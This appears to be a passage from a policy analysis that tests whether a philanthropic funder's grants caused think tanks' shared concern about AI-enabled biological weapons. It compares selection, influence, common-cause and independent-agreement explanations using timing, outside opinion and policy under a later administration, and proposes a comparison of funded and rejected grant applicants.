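Besides selection and influence, the shared view may have arisen because funder and grantees all reacted to the same event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the release of powerful AI models, or because they examined the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When grantees take up the subject | People without the money | Disagreement among grantees | Under a hostile administration |
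|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Related worries are older than the grant | People with similar backgrounds agree; others may not | Mostly about details, because the donor passed over skeptics | Grantees keep the view |
| Influence | After a grant, or after the donor's interests change | Similar experts are less worried | Rare, and rarest where the donor pays most | Officials drop the view once the donor's contacts lose access |
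| Common cause | Soon after the same event | They agree at about the same time | Ordinary | The view lasts while AI keeps improving |
| Independent agreement | At different times, as evidence persuades each group | They agree after studying evidence of their own | Shrinks as the evidence improves | The view follows the evidence |

### Timing

The four main grantees received their first known grants over more than six years, but all became prominent on AI and biological weapons within about four months of one another.

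| Grantee | First known grant | Early prominent work on AI and biological weapons | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | October 2016 | Washington meeting, November 2023 | About 7 years |
| NTI | February 2017 | Expert workshop, August 2023 | About 6½ years |
| CSET | January 2019 | Senate testimony, September 2023 | About 4½ years |
| RAND | April 2023 | Senate testimony, September 2023 | About 5 months |

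If the grants had prompted the interest in AI, Johns Hopkins and NTI would probably have shown it years before RAND. Instead, all four became prominent on the subject about a year after ChatGPT appeared, though they may have done less noticeable work earlier. Groups that did not depend on this donor were also active then. Anthropic warned Congress about biological misuse in 2023, OpenAI published its own experiment the following January, and the British government held a summit on AI safety.

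This is strong evidence that new models were the common cause. The pandemic fits the dates much less well, since it began in 2020 and these grantees did not become prominent on AI and biology until more than three years later. It may have made officials more willing to listen, because they already knew what an outbreak could do.

Open Philanthropy might still have prompted its grantees all at once by taking a new interest in AI and biology in 2023. The stated purposes of its grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI that year don't mention AI, but program officers could have raised it in conversation. Its published strategy seems to have given AI-designed bioweapons more prominence only after the grantees did, so the grantees may have partly persuaded the donor. Donor influence is considerably more plausible for groups deciding what to study now than it was in 2023, because of the 2026 call for proposals.

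The timing is less informative for RAND, because Jason Matheny's arrival could explain both the gifts and the testimony. A common cause can't explain why these particular organizations already had specialists when the new models arrived. Several years of grants for biosecurity staff partly explain this at Johns Hopkins and NTI.

### People without the money

Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* (July 2026) reported that almost all the AI leaders its reporters privately asked named a killer pathogen as the risk that worried them most. The month before, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons, along with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta. These companies compete fiercely, and none of them needs a grant from Coefficient Giving.

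Their agreement weakens the influence theory less than it might seem. OpenAI and Anthropic both had early money from Open Philanthropy or its donors, and Google DeepMind has an older tie to the same intellectual circle. According to Campos and Schiff, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first investor. The companies' leaders could have learned the argument from the community that Open Philanthropy later funded, without depending on its money. They may also prefer to discuss a danger that only a very powerful product could cause.

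Axios' question is also limited because a person can name a pathogen as the worst danger and still consider it improbable. Axios itself said the scenario was not likely.

The same article reports a survey in which 272 researchers assessed 24 AI risks. They gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the financial threshold, so the 12% is not an estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic. Some respondents may also have received money from the same donors, but the group taking the danger seriously is still sizable.

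However, not everyone outside the network agrees. The National Academies' committee and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology were more skeptical, even though the commission had some contact with the network through the Horizon fellow in Senator Todd Young's office.

Views among people the donor has not funded range from deep concern to considerable doubt. Grantees' views also span that range, although the major grantees seem to lean more toward concern. Selection, influence or both could explain this, since the donor looked for people who already took biological attack seriously and its funding could also have changed grantees' views.

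### Disagreement among grantees

Among these three grantees, greater dependence on the donor did not go with greater alarm. CSET was the most dependent, followed by Johns Hopkins and then RAND. In 2023 the order of alarm was close to the reverse, with RAND's Jeff Alstott the most worried and CSET's director the least.

Three organizations are too few for a correlation to mean much, and Alstott's part of RAND may have depended on the donor far more than RAND as a whole did. But the pattern and the opposite conclusions in RAND's own papers are both hard to reconcile with the idea that the donor simply paid organizations to raise alarm.

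Grantees disagree about how large the risk is, how soon it will come and which safeguards would work. They rarely argue that AI and biology deserve less attention, or that the money should go to hospital infections or biased software instead. This pattern fits better with selection and filtering, because an expert who held either view would have little reason to apply for these grants and little chance of getting one.

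Independent agreement is the weakest of the four explanations for 2023. Controlled experiments had barely begun, NTI's experts disagreed about much of the threat, and several papers relied on the same uncontrolled classroom exercise. It was still reasonable to want precautions, because waiting for proof of a pandemic risk could do great harm. But the people who wanted them shared this concern before there was evidence that might have led each of them to it separately. The explanation has become stronger since, particularly for written planning, where Scale AI and Anthropic have both measured large gains with different participants and tasks.

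### A hostile administration

The concern about AI and biology remained in federal policy under Trump, which suggests that it did not depend on the network's friends in the Biden White House. The 2025 AI Action Plan included it, and the White House issued its stricter DNA screening rules about seven weeks after Trump called fears of AI a hoax.

Officials who called the network's ideology dangerous had clear political reasons to reject a policy that RAND and NTI had promoted, but they strengthened it. This is some of the best evidence against the strong form of the influence theory. Safeguards against biological attack evidently appealed to these officials for their own reasons, such as national security.

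It is weaker evidence about the AI part of the narrative, because DNA screening is an old idea that makes sense without chatbots. The officials were also attacking a different claim, that people will lose control of AI. Trump told an audience that "the robots will not be taking over." He and his staff could reject that claim and still believe in the danger of bioterrorism. But the same administration proposed testing AI models for biological risks, which makes sense only if AI might add to those risks.

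Influence could also survive a change of president, for example through Horizon's alumni in government. A donor that trains people for years hopes their knowledge will outlast any one administration. But these people could now succeed only by persuading officials who disliked their sponsors, which is a harder test of their arguments than persuading a friendly White House.

### A better test

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for biosecurity proposals would allow a much better test than any of the above. The funder will have rejected some applicants that were nearly as good as those it accepted. Researchers could compare applicants that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, recording what each organization had said about AI and biology before applying and reading what it publishes over the next three years. If the two sets were similar at the start and only the funded organizations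 became more worried, the grants would be the likely reason. If both changed equally, a common cause would be more likely.

Grants for work unrelated to AI would be especially useful for testing the donor's influence. A group funded to work on air disinfection has no contractual reason to write about chatbots. If such groups began to write about them more often than rejected applicants with similar projects, they would probably be responding to the donor's wider interests. For this comparison, Coefficient Giving would have to share its records of rejected proposals, and the researchers would need funding from another source.
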